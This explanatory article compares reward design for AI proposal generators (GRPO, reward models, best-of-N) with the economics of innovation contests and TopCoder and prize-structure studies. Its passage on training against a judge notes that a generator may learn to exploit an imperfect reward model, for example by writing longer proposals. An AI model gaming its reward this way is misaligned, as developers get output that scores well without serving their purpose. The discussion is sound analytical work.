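# Designing rewards for AI-generated proposals: lessons from innovation contests

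## What does it mean to reward an AI for its proposals, and what have contests to do with it?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now write research ideas, experiment plans and designs in large numbers. Each is a proposal, a written plan for something nobody has done yet. A developer who wants better proposals can train the model that writes them (the generator) to earn higher scores from a judge, which may be an expert, a panel or another model. Innovation contests work in much the same way, with a sponsor who posts a problem and pays for the best solution. In both settings, the judging rule affects what gets proposed. The rule consists of the criteria, their weights and the way scores turn into a ranking or a reward.

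Tong, Li and colleagues built one such system, described in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026). Their generator receives the title and abstract of a highly cited recent paper and a request for a follow-up idea of high academic value. It writes eight ideas per paper, each with a title and an abstract. One of the papers argued that a common method of training models to reason mostly amplifies what they can already do. In response, the trained generator proposed a bonus, during training, for promising lines of reasoning that the model would otherwise rarely try.

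A judge model then compares every pair of the eight ideas, which takes 28 comparisons. Each time, it picks the idea it predicts will get more citations. An idea's score is its share of wins, so one that beats five of the other seven gets 5/7, or about 0.71. Training then adjusts the generator's parameters to make the winning texts more likely and the losing texts less likely. Because the same parameters produce the ideas for every paper, each adjustment also affects the ideas for other papers. The training set held 4,000 papers.

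A jury of three strong language models preferred the larger generator's ideas after training to those of its untrained version for 81.5% of the test papers. That is a big shift, but the jury answered the same question about citations that the judge had answered during training, and nobody carried out any of the ideas. The figure therefore measures how other models rate the ideas on that one criterion.

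### The two uses of a judge

Tong and colleagues trained their judge on about 720,000 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, in which one paper had at least eight more citations than the other. This makes it a reward model: a model trained to predict which of several outputs people, or some other evidence, would favour. Many reward models give each output a number of its own instead of comparing outputs directly. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual recipe. People compare pairs of outputs, and the model learns scores that make their choices probable under the rule

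P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Two outputs with equal scores have even odds of winning. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding ten points to every output would leave every prediction the same. A score of 7 is therefore meaningless without the alternatives' scores.

Other judges need no special training. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) use a frozen copy of their generator to check each research plan against ten requirements drawn from a published paper. The score is the share of requirements the plan meets, minus a full point if the plan runs over 750 words. *Debate as Reward* (2026) takes its score from several judge models that deliberate, which is closer to a human jury.

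A developer can use any judge in two ways. The first is best-of-N selection, in which the generator writes N proposals, the judge scores them, and the developer keeps the top one. *IDEAREWARD* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this with seven candidate ideas for each of 60 research topics. Selection doesn't improve the generator, so its next seven ideas will be no better than the last seven, and the developer will again pay for six ideas it discards.

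The other use of the score is as a reward, the number that training pushes the generator to increase. The developer samples and judges proposals during training, and hopes that a single proposal from the trained generator will be as good as a selected one was before.

The two uses differ most when the judge is wrong. If it overrates long proposals, best-of-N selection sometimes gives the developer a long, mediocre proposal, but it is one the generator would have written anyway. In training, the error compounds because the generator learns to write longer proposals and the judge rewards them again. Liu and colleagues warn that a generator may learn to exploit the weaknesses of an imperfect reward model, which is called gaming. Partly for this reason, developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

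### From scores to advantages

Both Tong and colleagues and Goel and colleagues used group-relative training, in full Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. The generator writes several proposals for the same prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. The size and direction of the push on each proposal is its advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

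Take four proposals that score 6, 7, 7 and 8. The mean is 7, so the differences from it are −1, 0, 0 and +1. The average of their squares is 0.5, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is about 0.71. Dividing gives advantages of about −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Training makes the 8 more likely and the 6 less likely, while the two 7s have no pull either way. (The exact figures depend on how one computes the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. Dividing the sum of squares by three instead of four, as statisticians often do with samples, gives ±1.22.)

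Under this formula, a lenient judge who adds two points to every score does not change the advantages, because the mean also rises by two. But a proposal's advantage depends on the other scores in its group. A 7 next to three 9s has an advantage of −1.73, although a 7 counted as neutral in the first group. If all the proposals tie, every difference from the mean is zero and the generator learns nothing from the group.

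Dividing by the standard deviation also means that scores of 6.9, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1 yield the same advantages as 6, 7, 7 and 8. A gap of a tenth of a point may be just noise in the judge's scores, but it affects the generator's training as much as a gap of a full point. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses a variant that subtracts the mean without dividing, which would keep the small gap small.

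In the tournament of Tong and colleagues, rewards are entirely relative. Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the average share of wins is always one half. If the judge ranks the eight ideas consistently, the advantages are always about +1.53 for the winner, then +1.09, +0.65 and +0.22, and the same values with a minus sign for the bottom four. Eight brilliant ideas would therefore receive the same advantages as eight dull ones. This is a fixed schedule of prizes by rank, which is more or less how a contest works.

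### The parts of a contest

*Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2008) defines an innovation contest as one in which a firm posts a problem to independent solvers and gives an award to whoever produces the best solution. Its main example is InnoCentive, a company that ran hundreds of these contests a year for clients. One client wanted a product concept for a child-proof medicine container. InnoCentive helped clients write the problem statement and rules, then showed them to 95,000 registered solvers. Some solvers started work, and fewer submitted anything. A client reviewed the submissions and, if one was useful, bought the rights to it, typically for $10,000 to $50,000.

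The parts correspond to those of a training run as follows.

| Innovation contest | Training a generator |
|---|---|
| Sponsor, who sets the problem and pays | Developer, who writes the prompt and pays for the computing |
| Entrants, each with a submission | Samples from the generator, each a proposal |
| Jury | Judge model |
| Published criteria | Rubric or question put to the judge model |
| Prize | Reward |

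Best-of-N selection resembles a single contest, with one problem, several entries and one winner. Training is closer to a long series of contests in which the results of each round change the entries in the next. The match is loosest in the second row, because samples don't choose, as entrants do, whether to take part, how hard to work or how much risk to take.

The comparison is useful because sponsors and developers want similar things and can go wrong in similar ways. Terwiesch and Xu observe that a research department would rather have 100 bad ideas and one outstanding one than 101 good ones, because it will develop only the best. A manager of salespeople would prefer the opposite, since every salesperson's revenue counts. A developer who wants one excellent experiment to run has the same preference as the research department, but the group-relative formula gives credit to every above-average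 proposal, even if none is outstanding. Terwiesch and Xu also argue that a contest without well-designed rules will be inefficient, because solvers follow their own incentives. Economists have worked on those rules for decades, whereas rewards for AI proposals are only a few years old.

### Why a proposal is harder to reward than a maths answer

When a model answers a maths problem, a program can compare the answer with the known solution and immediately return a reward of 1 or 0, using very little compute. Developers can similarly check code by running it against tests, but a proposal has no known correct answer to compare it with.

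A proposal's value appears late. Citations take years to accumulate, and Tong and colleagues concede that some papers attract few at first and become influential much later. A training run needs scores within minutes, so the judge has to predict that value from very little information. The follow-up idea about promising but rarely tried lines of reasoning, for example, was an abstract that reported successful experiments in mathematics and programming, although no one had run them. A judge that reads only the abstract can assess little more than whether such results sound plausible and whether people would cite them.

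Finding out sooner whether a proposal works is expensive. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes training with an execution reward, which is measured by carrying out the proposal. The proposals were ideas for improving the training of AI models, which are especially convenient to test because a computer can run the whole experiment. Even so, each idea occupied one graphics processor in one setting and eight in the other, so a batch of 256 ideas took 256 processors in the first and a batch of 128 took 1,024 in the second. In medicine, this kind of reward is hardly possible. Goel and colleagues note that nobody can build a faithful enough simulator there, and that letting a half-trained generator learn by trial and error in the real world would waste resources and raise ethical problems.

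The designer of a reward must also decide what to measure. Xin and colleagues reduced the review criteria of three machine-learning conferences to four dimensions: novelty, feasibility, significance and clarity. A reward is one number, so the judging rule has to combine the scores on these dimensions, and the weights can decide the winner. Suppose proposal A scores 9 for novelty and 4 for feasibility, and proposal B scores 6 and 7. With equal weights, they tie at 6.5. With 60% of the weight on novelty, A wins by 7.0 to 6.4; with 60% on feasibility, B wins by 6.6 to 6.0.

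### Novelty, feasibility, quality and diversity

Everyday speech runs these words together, but a judging rule can reward one of them and damage another.

Novelty is how far a proposal differs from what people already know or have tried, so a judge who doesn't know the literature well may mistake an old idea for a new one. Feasibility is how likely it is that someone can carry out the proposal with the means available, so it depends on who would do the work. An experiment that needs 1,024 processors is feasible for a large company but not for most students.

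Quality is how well the proposal serves the sponsor's purpose overall, and the other two contribute to it. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) treats a creative scientific idea as one that is both novel and valuable, where value covers whether the idea is correct, plausible, feasible or useful. Novelty without value gives arbitrary or incoherent ideas, while valuable ideas that aren't novel are small steps or repetitions. A high score for either one is therefore a poor substitute for a judgement of quality, though it may be much easier to obtain.

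Diversity is a property of a set of proposals, not of a single proposal. Suppose eight entrants in the child-proof container contest all submit a lid that measures the user's grip strength, which nobody has tried before. Every entry is novel, but the set has almost no diversity, so if the lid turns out to be too expensive, the sponsor has no alternative. Eight different closures that are each already on sale somewhere would make a diverse set with no novel entries.

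A judge that scores proposals one at a time cannot detect repetition, so it gives the eighth copy of a good idea the same score as the first. Group-relative training then reinforces each copy that scores above the group average.

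## What does contest theory predict about prizes, entrants and risk?

Much of contest theory goes back to the question of why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, when their skills can't have grown that much overnight. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) explained the president's salary as a prize that makes the people below work harder for the chance to win it.

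The basic contest has two entrants. Each chooses how much effort to put in, and output equals effort plus luck. The entrant with the higher output gets the prize W1 and the other gets W2. The margin of victory doesn't affect the prizes. Effort e costs C(e), and each further unit costs more than the one before.

Suppose both entrants are working equally hard, and one of them considers doing slightly more. The extra work changes the result only if the two would otherwise have nearly tied. Write g(0) for the density of near-ties, that is, the probability density of the difference between the two entrants' luck, taken at zero. A little more effort then raises the chance of winning at the rate g(0), and winning is worth W1 − W2 more than losing. Each entrant adds effort until the gain from one more unit equals its cost:

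C′(e) = (W1 − W2) · g(0)

If each entrant's luck follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, g(0) is about 0.28/σ. Suppose the gap between the prizes is 100 and effort e costs e²/2, so the marginal cost of effort is e. With σ = 10, each entrant chooses an effort of 2.8. With σ = 20, near-ties are half as common and effort drops to 1.4. The sponsor would have to double the gap to restore the original effort.

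Effort depends only on the gap between the winner's and loser's prizes. Prizes of 1,100 and 1,000 produce exactly as much work as prizes of 100 and 0, but cost the sponsor far more. The level of the prizes affects only whether people enter.

### What a ranking hides

Luck in this condition means luck that differs between entrants. Lazear and Rosen also consider errors that affect everyone equally, such as a supervisor who marks all workers too harshly or a bad year for the whole firm. These errors cancel out when entrants are compared, as a lenient judge's extra points do in group-relative training.

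This protection also makes each entrant's result depend on the rival's luck. Suppose individual luck has a variance of 1. If the common error has a variance of 4, the noise in pay by individual output has a variance of 5, while the noise in a comparison of two entrants has a variance of only 2. If the common error has a variance of 0.25, the comparison is noisier, with a variance of 2 against 1.25. Green and Stokey (1983), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, describe a rival as a standard that moves at random. They prove that, for entrants who dislike risk, a contest does worse than individual contracts when there is no common error and better when the variance of the common error is large enough. With many entrants, rank measures very accurately what each of them achieved apart from the common error.

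A ranking also hides a drop in effort that all entrants share. If both entrants cut their effort by two units, each still wins half the time with less work, and a sponsor who sees only who came first cannot detect the change. Lazear and Rosen assume that the entrants neither communicate nor collude. Dye (1984), in *The Trouble with Tournaments*, counts this kind of collusion among the main weaknesses of tournaments, and Chen, in *Divide and Conquer*, considers it quite common in bureaucracies. An agreement to collude is fragile between strangers who meet once, because either would benefit from secretly working a little harder. Colleagues who compete every year have more reason to keep to it.

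A fixed standard closes this gap. Lazear and Rosen show that a firm can get the same effort by paying more to anyone whose output passes a set level. Two workers who slack together would then both be more likely to miss it. Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang, in *Tournaments with Reserve Performance*, combine a standard with ranking, so an entrant must both pass a minimum and rank high enough to win a prize. For a broad family of luck distributions that includes the normal, they find that the best design sets the minimum at the most likely level of performance and gives all the prize money to the winner. The drawback is that the common error matters again, since an unusually harsh judge may find that nobody has passed.

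### Why more entrants can mean less effort and a better winner

In Lazear and Rosen's model, the firm sells the output of both workers, but the sponsor of an innovation contest usually wants only the best entry. Terwiesch and Xu built their model around that difference. They distinguish three types of project by what makes an entry good. In an expertise-based project, such as adapting an existing process to a new factory, quality depends on knowledge and effort, with no luck involved. In a trial-and-error project, such as finding a pill that reduces grey hair, entrants run experiments and submit the best result. In an ideation project, such as designing a child-proof container, everyone is equally qualified and nobody can foresee the sponsor's taste.

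For ideation projects, the model is

quality = β + r(e) + noise

where β is the expertise that all entrants share (set to zero below) and r(e) is the return on effort. With r(e) = ln(e), every doubling of effort adds about 0.7 points. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. Its mean is zero, and a scale μ sets its spread.

Terwiesch and Xu chose this distribution because it let them solve both parts of the problem. An entrant's chance of winning is exp(r(e)/μ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all entrants. With two entrants and μ = 1, this is the formula that reward models use to turn a difference in scores into a probability of winning. The highest of n noise draws has an expected value of μ ln(n).

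Terwiesch and Xu then look for an equilibrium, a level of effort from which no entrant would gain by departing alone. When all n entrants work equally hard, each wins with probability 1/n. A small improvement in one entry raises its chance of winning at the rate (1/n)(1 − 1/n)/μ, or (n − 1)/(μn²). Effort improves quality at the rate 1/e. With a prize A and a cost of 1 per unit of effort, each entrant stops when

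A · (1/e) · (n − 1)/(μn²) = 1

so that

e = A(n − 1)/(μn²)

expected best quality = ln(e) + μ ln(n)

For a prize of 100, these formulas give the following results.

| Entrants | Effort of each (μ = 2) | Average quality (μ = 2) | Best quality (μ = 2) | Best quality (μ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 0.5 | −0.7 | 8.5 | 4.6 |

Going from 2 entrants to 100 cuts each person's effort by 96%, which takes 3.2 points off every entry. With μ = 2, the additional draws add 7.8 points to the expected best, so it rises by 4.6 points overall. With μ = 1, the loss is the same but the additional draws add only 3.9 points, and the expected best rises slowly towards a ceiling of 4.6, however many people enter. In both cases, a sponsor who cared about the average entry would want as few entrants as possible.

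Terwiesch and Xu conclude that open entry is always best for ideation projects when only the top entry counts, but their proof requires μ to be at least as large as the return on effort, which is 1 in this example. The result therefore covers problems where luck and taste matter at least as much as work. With μ = 0.5 and ten entrants, the formula would have each entrant spend 18 for a one-in-ten chance of winning 100, so people would stay away.

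### The case for admitting only two

The usual advice before Terwiesch and Xu was to keep research contests small. They attribute this advice to Taylor (1995), Fullerton and McAfee (1999) and Che and Gale (2003), and report that the last two papers would potentially limit a contest to two entrants. Two entrants are enough to create competition, and they have little reason to limit their effort because each has an even chance of winning.

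*Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a contest in which the sponsor ranks everyone who registers by ability, admits the top few and wants to maximize the highest individual effort. The best design admits two people and gives the whole purse to the winner. Compared with an open contest for a single prize among n people, it multiplies the highest effort by a factor that grows in proportion to the logarithm of n.

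That proof relies heavily on two assumptions. The first is that output depends only on effort, so another entrant adds no chance of a lucky success. The second is that the sponsor already knows who the ablest people are. Neither holds for a firm that posts a chemistry problem to thousands of strangers. If the firm admitted two of them at random, it would probably exclude whoever had the best idea.

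Random results alone don't determine whether a model favors more entrants, because results in Taylor's model are random too. *Innovation and Crowdsourcing Contests* (Körpeoğlu, 2015) describes each of Taylor's entrants as experimenting until a result reaches a chosen standard. Terwiesch and Xu reach the opposite conclusion for their own trial-and-error projects by counting experiments across the whole field. With a prize of 100 and a cost of 1 per experiment, two entrants run 25 each, ten run 9 each, and a hundred run about one each, so the total rises from 50 to 90 to 99. Ten experiments are worth the same to the sponsor whether one entrant runs them all or two divide them, so the sponsor gains from the higher total even though each entrant does less.

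A large contest can still fail because taking part is costly. *Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) studies people who decide only whether to search for something, such as a software flaw, at a cost known only to themselves. Inviting more people lowers each person's expected chance of winning the prize, so some who would have searched decide not to. This can reduce the chance that anyone finds the flaw. An unlimited crowd guarantees success only if some people can search at no cost or enjoy it enough to search anyway.

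In their analysis of expertise, Terwiesch and Xu concluded that every entrant works less as the field grows. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* (Körpeoğlu and Cho, 2017) corrected this mistake and showed that the strongest entrants may work harder. New rivals lower everyone's chance of winning, but they also raise the standard of the likely runner-up, which gives the strongest entrants a reason to work harder.

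Körpeoğlu's thesis traces the error to a differential equation that Terwiesch and Xu solved by a method that doesn't apply to it. In one of the thesis's examples, ten entrants have expertise spread evenly between 0 and 4. The faulty formula gives an entrant with expertise 3 an effort of 0.75, but if everyone else followed that formula, this entrant would do best with 0.25. In the corrected theory, weak entrants hardly react to new rivals because they already expect to lose, middling ones reduce their effort, and the strongest may increase theirs. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti found this pattern in programming contests in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*.

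The correction makes open contests attractive in more cases. It doesn't change the figures in the table, because entrants in an ideation project all have the same expertise. Even among equals, whether effort falls depends on how luck is distributed. Körpeoğlu shows that if high draws are more common than low ones, additional rivals can raise everyone's effort, and Drugov and Ryvkin (2019), in *The Shape of Luck and Competition in Tournaments*, examine this dependence in general. The Gumbel distribution is a convenient choice, and a sponsor can't assume that its result for effort holds under other distributions.

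### One prize or several

A sponsor with a fixed prize budget must also decide how to divide it. *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2001) analyses contests in which entrants differ in ability, know only their own ability, and win by effort alone. A single first prize brings out the most effort if each extra unit of effort is no harder than the last, but several prizes may do better if each extra unit is harder. In that case, the strongest entrants are already working at a level where doing more is very hard, so a larger first prize increases their effort only slightly. A second prize gives entrants of middling ability a prize they could realistically win.

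For ideation projects, Terwiesch and Xu find that one prize beats two, and their proof also shows by how much. With a first prize A1 and a second prize A2, equilibrium effort (for the logarithmic return) is proportional to

A1(n − 1)² + A2(n² − 3n + 1)

With two entrants, the multipliers are 1 and −1, so effort depends only on the gap between the prizes, as in Lazear and Rosen's condition. With three entrants, the multipliers are 4 and 1, and splitting a purse of 100 equally between first and second prize lowers effort from 11.1 to 6.9 when μ = 2. With ten entrants, they are 81 and 71, and the same split lowers effort only from 4.5 to 4.2 and the expected quality of the best entry by 0.06 points. A sponsor who has other reasons to offer a second prize can therefore do so in a large field with almost no loss of quality.

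Some of those reasons come from further models. Körpeoğlu proves that a single prize is optimal for a large class of luck distributions, but finds exceptions when subjective judging creates a significant risk that an entry won't suit the sponsor's taste. Ghosh and Kleinberg (2014), in *Behavioral Mechanism Design*, consider people who choose whether to enter but not how hard to work. Travel photographers, for example, have usually taken their pictures before they hear of the competition. If entering costs everyone the same, the best design gives equal prizes to many of the top entries, because the sponsor only needs to persuade good photographers to take part. If the prize fund could cover 100 people's entry costs, the ideal number of prizes is somewhat below 100. When entry costs differ, the best entry in a winner-take-all contest is still, on average, at least a third as good as the best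 entry under the ideal design.

The amount of the prize can also depend on quality. Terwiesch and Xu compare a fixed prize with an award proportional to the winning entry's quality. They find that for any fixed prize in an ideation project, some proportional award brings out more effort at no greater cost to the sponsor. Unlike a fixed prize, the proportional award pays the winner for quality beyond what was needed to win. It also gives entrants a reason not to slack together, because mediocre winners get less.

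### Why a single prize rewards gambling

In Lazear and Rosen's model, entrants choose how much effort to make but not how much risk to take. A person writing a proposal usually chooses both, since a safe extension of known work and a risky idea may take the same time to write up.

Suppose a safe proposal always scores 7, while a bold one has a 20% chance of scoring 9 and otherwise scores 4, for an average of 5. Against one safe rival, the safe proposal is the better choice because it wins half the time (ties are broken at random), while the bold one wins only 20% of the time. Against nine safe rivals, a safe proposal wins only 10% of the time, but a bold one still wins whenever it scores 9. The bold proposal therefore doubles the chance of winning the prize, even though its average score is two points lower.

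A low score carries no extra penalty here, because fourth place and last place earn the same. Others will therefore switch to bold proposals too. Once nine entrants have switched, the tenth does better by staying safe, because it wins the 13% of contests in which every gamble fails. The expected best score is then 8.7, against 7 if all ten play safe, but the average score drops from 7 to 5.2. This is better for a sponsor who will develop only the winner, but worse for one who has to use all ten entries.

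Offering several prizes weakens the temptation to gamble. If the top five of ten entrants receive equal prizes, a safe proposal among safe rivals wins a prize half the time, while a bold one still wins only 20% of the time. The number of prizes affects both the kind of proposal people write and how hard they work on it. A sponsor who wants bold proposals needs rewards concentrated at the top and enough entrants that safe proposals rarely win. The gain also depends on the judges, because an entrant may gamble on fooling them instead of on a better idea.

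### Which results apply to samples from one model

Francis Galton asked in 1902 how to divide prize money between first and second place. Lazear and Rosen set his work aside because it deals with samples from fixed populations, where the reward structure has no effect on what people produce.

Best-of-N selection is this case, because it leaves the generator unchanged and samples don't choose how hard to work. A developer can give the generator more computing time for each proposal, but that is spending by the sponsor, not a response to a prize. Most of the theory of effort therefore doesn't apply, including the loss of 3.2 points in the worked example. The main argument for admitting only two entrants doesn't apply either, since adding a hundredth sample doesn't reduce the effort put into the other ninety-nine.

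Results about entry don't carry over to AI samples for the same reason. Samples don't choose whether to enter, so poor odds can't deter them, and the developer doesn't need extra prizes to cover entry costs. Ghosh and Kleinberg's photographers are like samples in that the quality of their work is already fixed, but they can still choose not to submit it.

The value of drawing many times still applies. Terwiesch and Xu's trial-and-error model fits a generator well, because a developer also draws repeatedly and keeps the best result. If the noise is Gumbel with scale μ and the draws are independent, N samples raise the expected best by μ ln(N) over a single draw. If each sample costs c, in the same units as quality, the developer should stop at N = μ/c. For μ = 1 and c = 0.01, that means 100 samples. The developer can order all 100 directly, whereas a contest with the ideal prize approaches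 that total only as the number of entrants grows, because each entrant holds back when there are few.

Part of incentive theory applies again when the generator is trained on the reward, because the reward then changes which proposals it tends to write. If bold proposals earn more reward on average, they become more common.

Tong and colleagues score each of eight ideas by its share of wins, which works against bold ideas in the example above. A bold idea placed among seven safe ones beats all of them 20% of the time and none of them otherwise, so its expected score is 0.2, while each safe idea's is slightly above 0.5. Rewarding only the top idea would favor the bold one, because it comes first 20% of the time and each safe idea does so about 11% of the time.

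As in contests, ranking AI-generated proposals against each other doesn't penalize a flaw they all share, although samples can't collude. If every proposal in a group ignores the same earlier study, training by rank can correct the omission only once a sample takes the study into account and scores higher as a result.

The independence assumption transfers worst to AI-generated proposals. Ten strangers designing a child-proof container draw on different experiences, whereas ten samples from one generator come from the same parameters and usually the same prompt. If all ten samples were identical, the expected gain of 2.3μ from ten draws would vanish. Real samples fall somewhere between identical and independent, so the hundredth proposal from a generator is usually worth less than the formula predicts. How much less depends on how similar the proposals are.

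## What have contest platforms shown about prizes and the number of entrants?

In Terwiesch and Xu's model, an additional entrant discourages the others but gives the sponsor one more chance of an outstanding entry. Which effect is larger depends on how much luck and taste matter, so a sponsor can't use the model alone to decide how many people to admit. Evidence from real contests is hard to interpret, because most contests take place only once, and a contest with more entrants may also have a bigger prize or an easier problem.

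### Crowded rooms at TopCoder

TopCoder, a company that obtains software for its clients through contests, also holds a contest almost every week to engage and rate its members. Several hundred programmers receive the same three problems and have 75 minutes to solve them. The company divides the programmers into virtual rooms of at most 20, and each competes mainly against the others in the same room. A correct program earns more points the sooner its author submits it, and a program that fails the automated tests earns nothing.

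Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, studied 9,661 of these contests from 2001 to 2007, counting each room's work on each problem as one contest. There were only 645 problems, so they could compare rooms that faced the same problem with different numbers of people. Nearly every room had between 15 and 20 people. The number varied largely by accident, because registrations rarely divide evenly into twenties and some people sign up but never appear. They also adjusted for the skill ratings of the people in each room.

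Each additional rival lowered the average score in a room by about 4.6 points. The typical room average was 283, so five more rivals lowered it by about 8%. Scores fell at every level the researchers checked, from 1.7 points per rival at the 25th percentile to 9.4 at the 90th. The top score in the room fell by only 0.9 points per rival, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. For the top score, the additional attempts roughly made up for each person's weaker performance.

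To test whether this balance depends on how uncertain a problem is, Boudreau and colleagues treated problems that draw on several fields of knowledge as more uncertain. TopCoder's designers label each problem with its fields, from a list of 16 that includes geometry, sorting and graph theory. About half the problems have a single label, and these can usually be solved with a standard method.

One single-label problem, about a bridge of overlapping playing cards that juts out from a table, required one well-known mathematical series, and 82% of the 264 submissions were correct. A problem about basketball strategy combined geometry, graph theory and mathematics. Of the 338 people who opened it, 47 submitted a program that passed the tests, and one participant said almost everybody had solved it differently.

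Scores varied more on problems with several labels. The highest-rated person in the room won about 7% less often with each additional label, although that estimate could be due to chance. The labels probably reflect some difficulty as well as uncertainty, as the basketball problem suggests.

| Problems | Effect of one more rival on the average score | Effect on the top score |
|---|---|---|
| All | −4.6 | −0.9 |
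| One field of knowledge | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Several fields | −2.3 | +2.2 |

On standard problems, additional rivals made even the best entry worse, with an estimated effect of −5.5. The evidence that they improve the best entry on uncertain problems, where the estimate is +2.2, is weaker. The difference between the two estimates is statistically significant, but the gain of 2.2 has a standard error of about 1.9 if they are independent, so the true effect could easily be zero. The researchers recommend open entry only for highly uncertain problems, but their data come from rooms of similar size and can't show whether a hundred entrants would do better than two.

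Cash prizes don't seem to explain why people did worse in rooms with more competitors. Only about a third of the contests offered cash, and in the rest, each additional rival lowered the average score by 5.7 points. Members also compete for public ratings, which companies such as Google and Microsoft use in recruiting. During the contest, a display shows them how skilled their rivals are and who has already submitted a program.

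A developer could run a similar comparison by sampling 5, 20 and 80 proposals for each of two sets of prompts, one with problems that have a standard method and one with problems that combine several fields. If the TopCoder pattern carries over, the best proposal will improve more with extra samples in the second set. The average shouldn't fall as it did on TopCoder, because the number of samples doesn't affect the effort put into each one. Extra samples may therefore be worthwhile even on problems where extra contestants were not. The developer would need a reliable measure of quality, though. TopCoder's tests identified the best program automatically, whereas a judge reading 80 proposals may overlook the best one.

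### Why the strongest entrants are different

The room averages hide differences in how people responded to rivals. The second TopCoder study, by Boudreau and colleagues, supported the corrected theory, in which only the strongest entrants work harder when they face new rivals. It covered 2,775 people in 755 rooms with cash prizes between 2005 and 2007. (Their 2013 working paper gives slightly higher counts, 2,796 people and 774 contests.) TopCoder assigned people to rooms at random in this period, so skilled programmers couldn't choose the emptier ones.

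Few participants score higher when more competitors are added. When the researchers estimated the effect of increasing a room from 17 to 19 people, only about 5% of their observations were in the range of skill where scores rose. Adding competitors may therefore help a sponsor who needs a single excellent program, but a sponsor who wants good work from most participants should expect somewhat worse results.

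The researchers then fitted Moldovanu and Sela's model to the data and used it to simulate rules that TopCoder hadn't tried. With 25 people in a room instead of 14, the mean score fell by 41 points and the maximum rose by 386. Larger rooms also need fewer prizes overall, because 25 people compete for the prizes that 14 competed for before. When the researchers put the savings back into the prizes in the simulation, the mean rose by 113 points and the maximum by 1,096.

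The simulation is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size, because the simulated gains at the top look too large for an ordinary room. Adding 11 people raises the simulated top score by 386 points, or about 35 points per person, whereas the room study found almost no change in the top score. This is probably because the simulated maximum is the score of someone at the very top of the skill scale, and few rooms contain such a person. The simulation also covers rooms smaller and larger than those in the data.

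Dividing people by skill also influenced the strongest. In the simulation, smaller divisions raised scores near the top of each division, where people had a better chance of a prize, and lowered them near the bottom, where people faced no competition from below. With two divisions, giving the upper one seven times the prize money of the lower one raised the maximum score in the upper division by about 1,226 points and lowered the maximum in the lower division by about 330. To get the same increase from bigger prizes alone, the sponsor would have to spend over 66% more.

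In group-relative training, the group's composition matters for a different reason. Suppose a generator writes four proposals that score 5, 6, 6 and 7. The best has an advantage of +1.41, so training makes it more likely. If the developer adds four proposals from a stronger model, with scores of 8, 8, 9 and 9, the mean rises to 7.25 and the 7 gets an advantage of −0.18, so training makes the weaker generator's best proposal less likely. A developer who trains several generators could test separate groups, like TopCoder's divisions, against mixed ones. Any benefit from separate groups would have to come from the change in advantages.

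TopCoder's results also seem to depend on motives other than cash. In the fitted model, effort that people would make with no hope of a prize accounts for 138 points, about half the average score of 271. The model also fits best when finishing as low as tenth is worth something, even though only the top two in each room received money. A generator is rewarded only through the judging rule, with nothing added for pride or reputation.

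### One prize of $15,000 or ten smaller ones

The TopCoder contests reward correct, fast programs and do not score novelty. Graff Zivin and Lyons (2021), in *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, tested whether a single large prize makes people's proposals more novel. They ran a software contest with the Mexican office of Thermo Fisher Scientific, a biotechnology company. Employees of technology firms and local science and engineering students had 54 hours to design software that would give small clinics and laboratories access to expensive medical equipment.

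The 132 entrants were 93 individuals and 39 teams. The researchers randomly assigned each entrant to one of two prize schemes after registration closed, so nobody could choose a scheme or decide whether to form a team after seeing it. Half competed for a single prize of $15,000. The other half competed for ten prizes with the same total: $6,000, $3,000, $1,500 and $900 for the top four, and $600 each for the next six.

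Six industry experts judged the entries on five equally weighted criteria: novelty compared with existing products, functionality, ease of use, range of uses and how well the entry addressed the problem. Graff Zivin and Lyons (2020) explain in the longer working paper of the same title that each entry went to three of the experts, who didn't know which prize scheme its author faced. The researchers converted each expert's scores to ranks, so that a generous expert wouldn't distort the comparison, and averaged the ranks. In the results below, higher numbers are better.

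| Result | Ten prizes | One prize | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of entrants who submitted | 30% | 33% | 0.71 |
| Novelty | 2.61 | 3.21 | 0.04 |
| Overall quality | 2.43 | 2.74 | 0.23 |

Novelty was nearly 25% higher with a single prize. Average ranks on the other four criteria were also slightly higher, but none of those differences was statistically significant. This is a better result for sponsors than the simple theory of gambling predicts, because under that theory bold entries should lower average quality. Given the published standard errors, a single prize is unlikely to have lowered the overall rank by more than about 0.2 points.

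The single $15,000 prize didn't reduce participation either. It drew submissions from 22 people or teams, compared with about 20 in the ten-prize scheme, where roughly half of them won money. In a survey before the results came out, at least 80% of respondents in each scheme said they preferred several prizes, as did the eventual winner of the $15,000. A sponsor who asked entrants which scheme they liked would probably have chosen the ten prizes, which produced less novelty.

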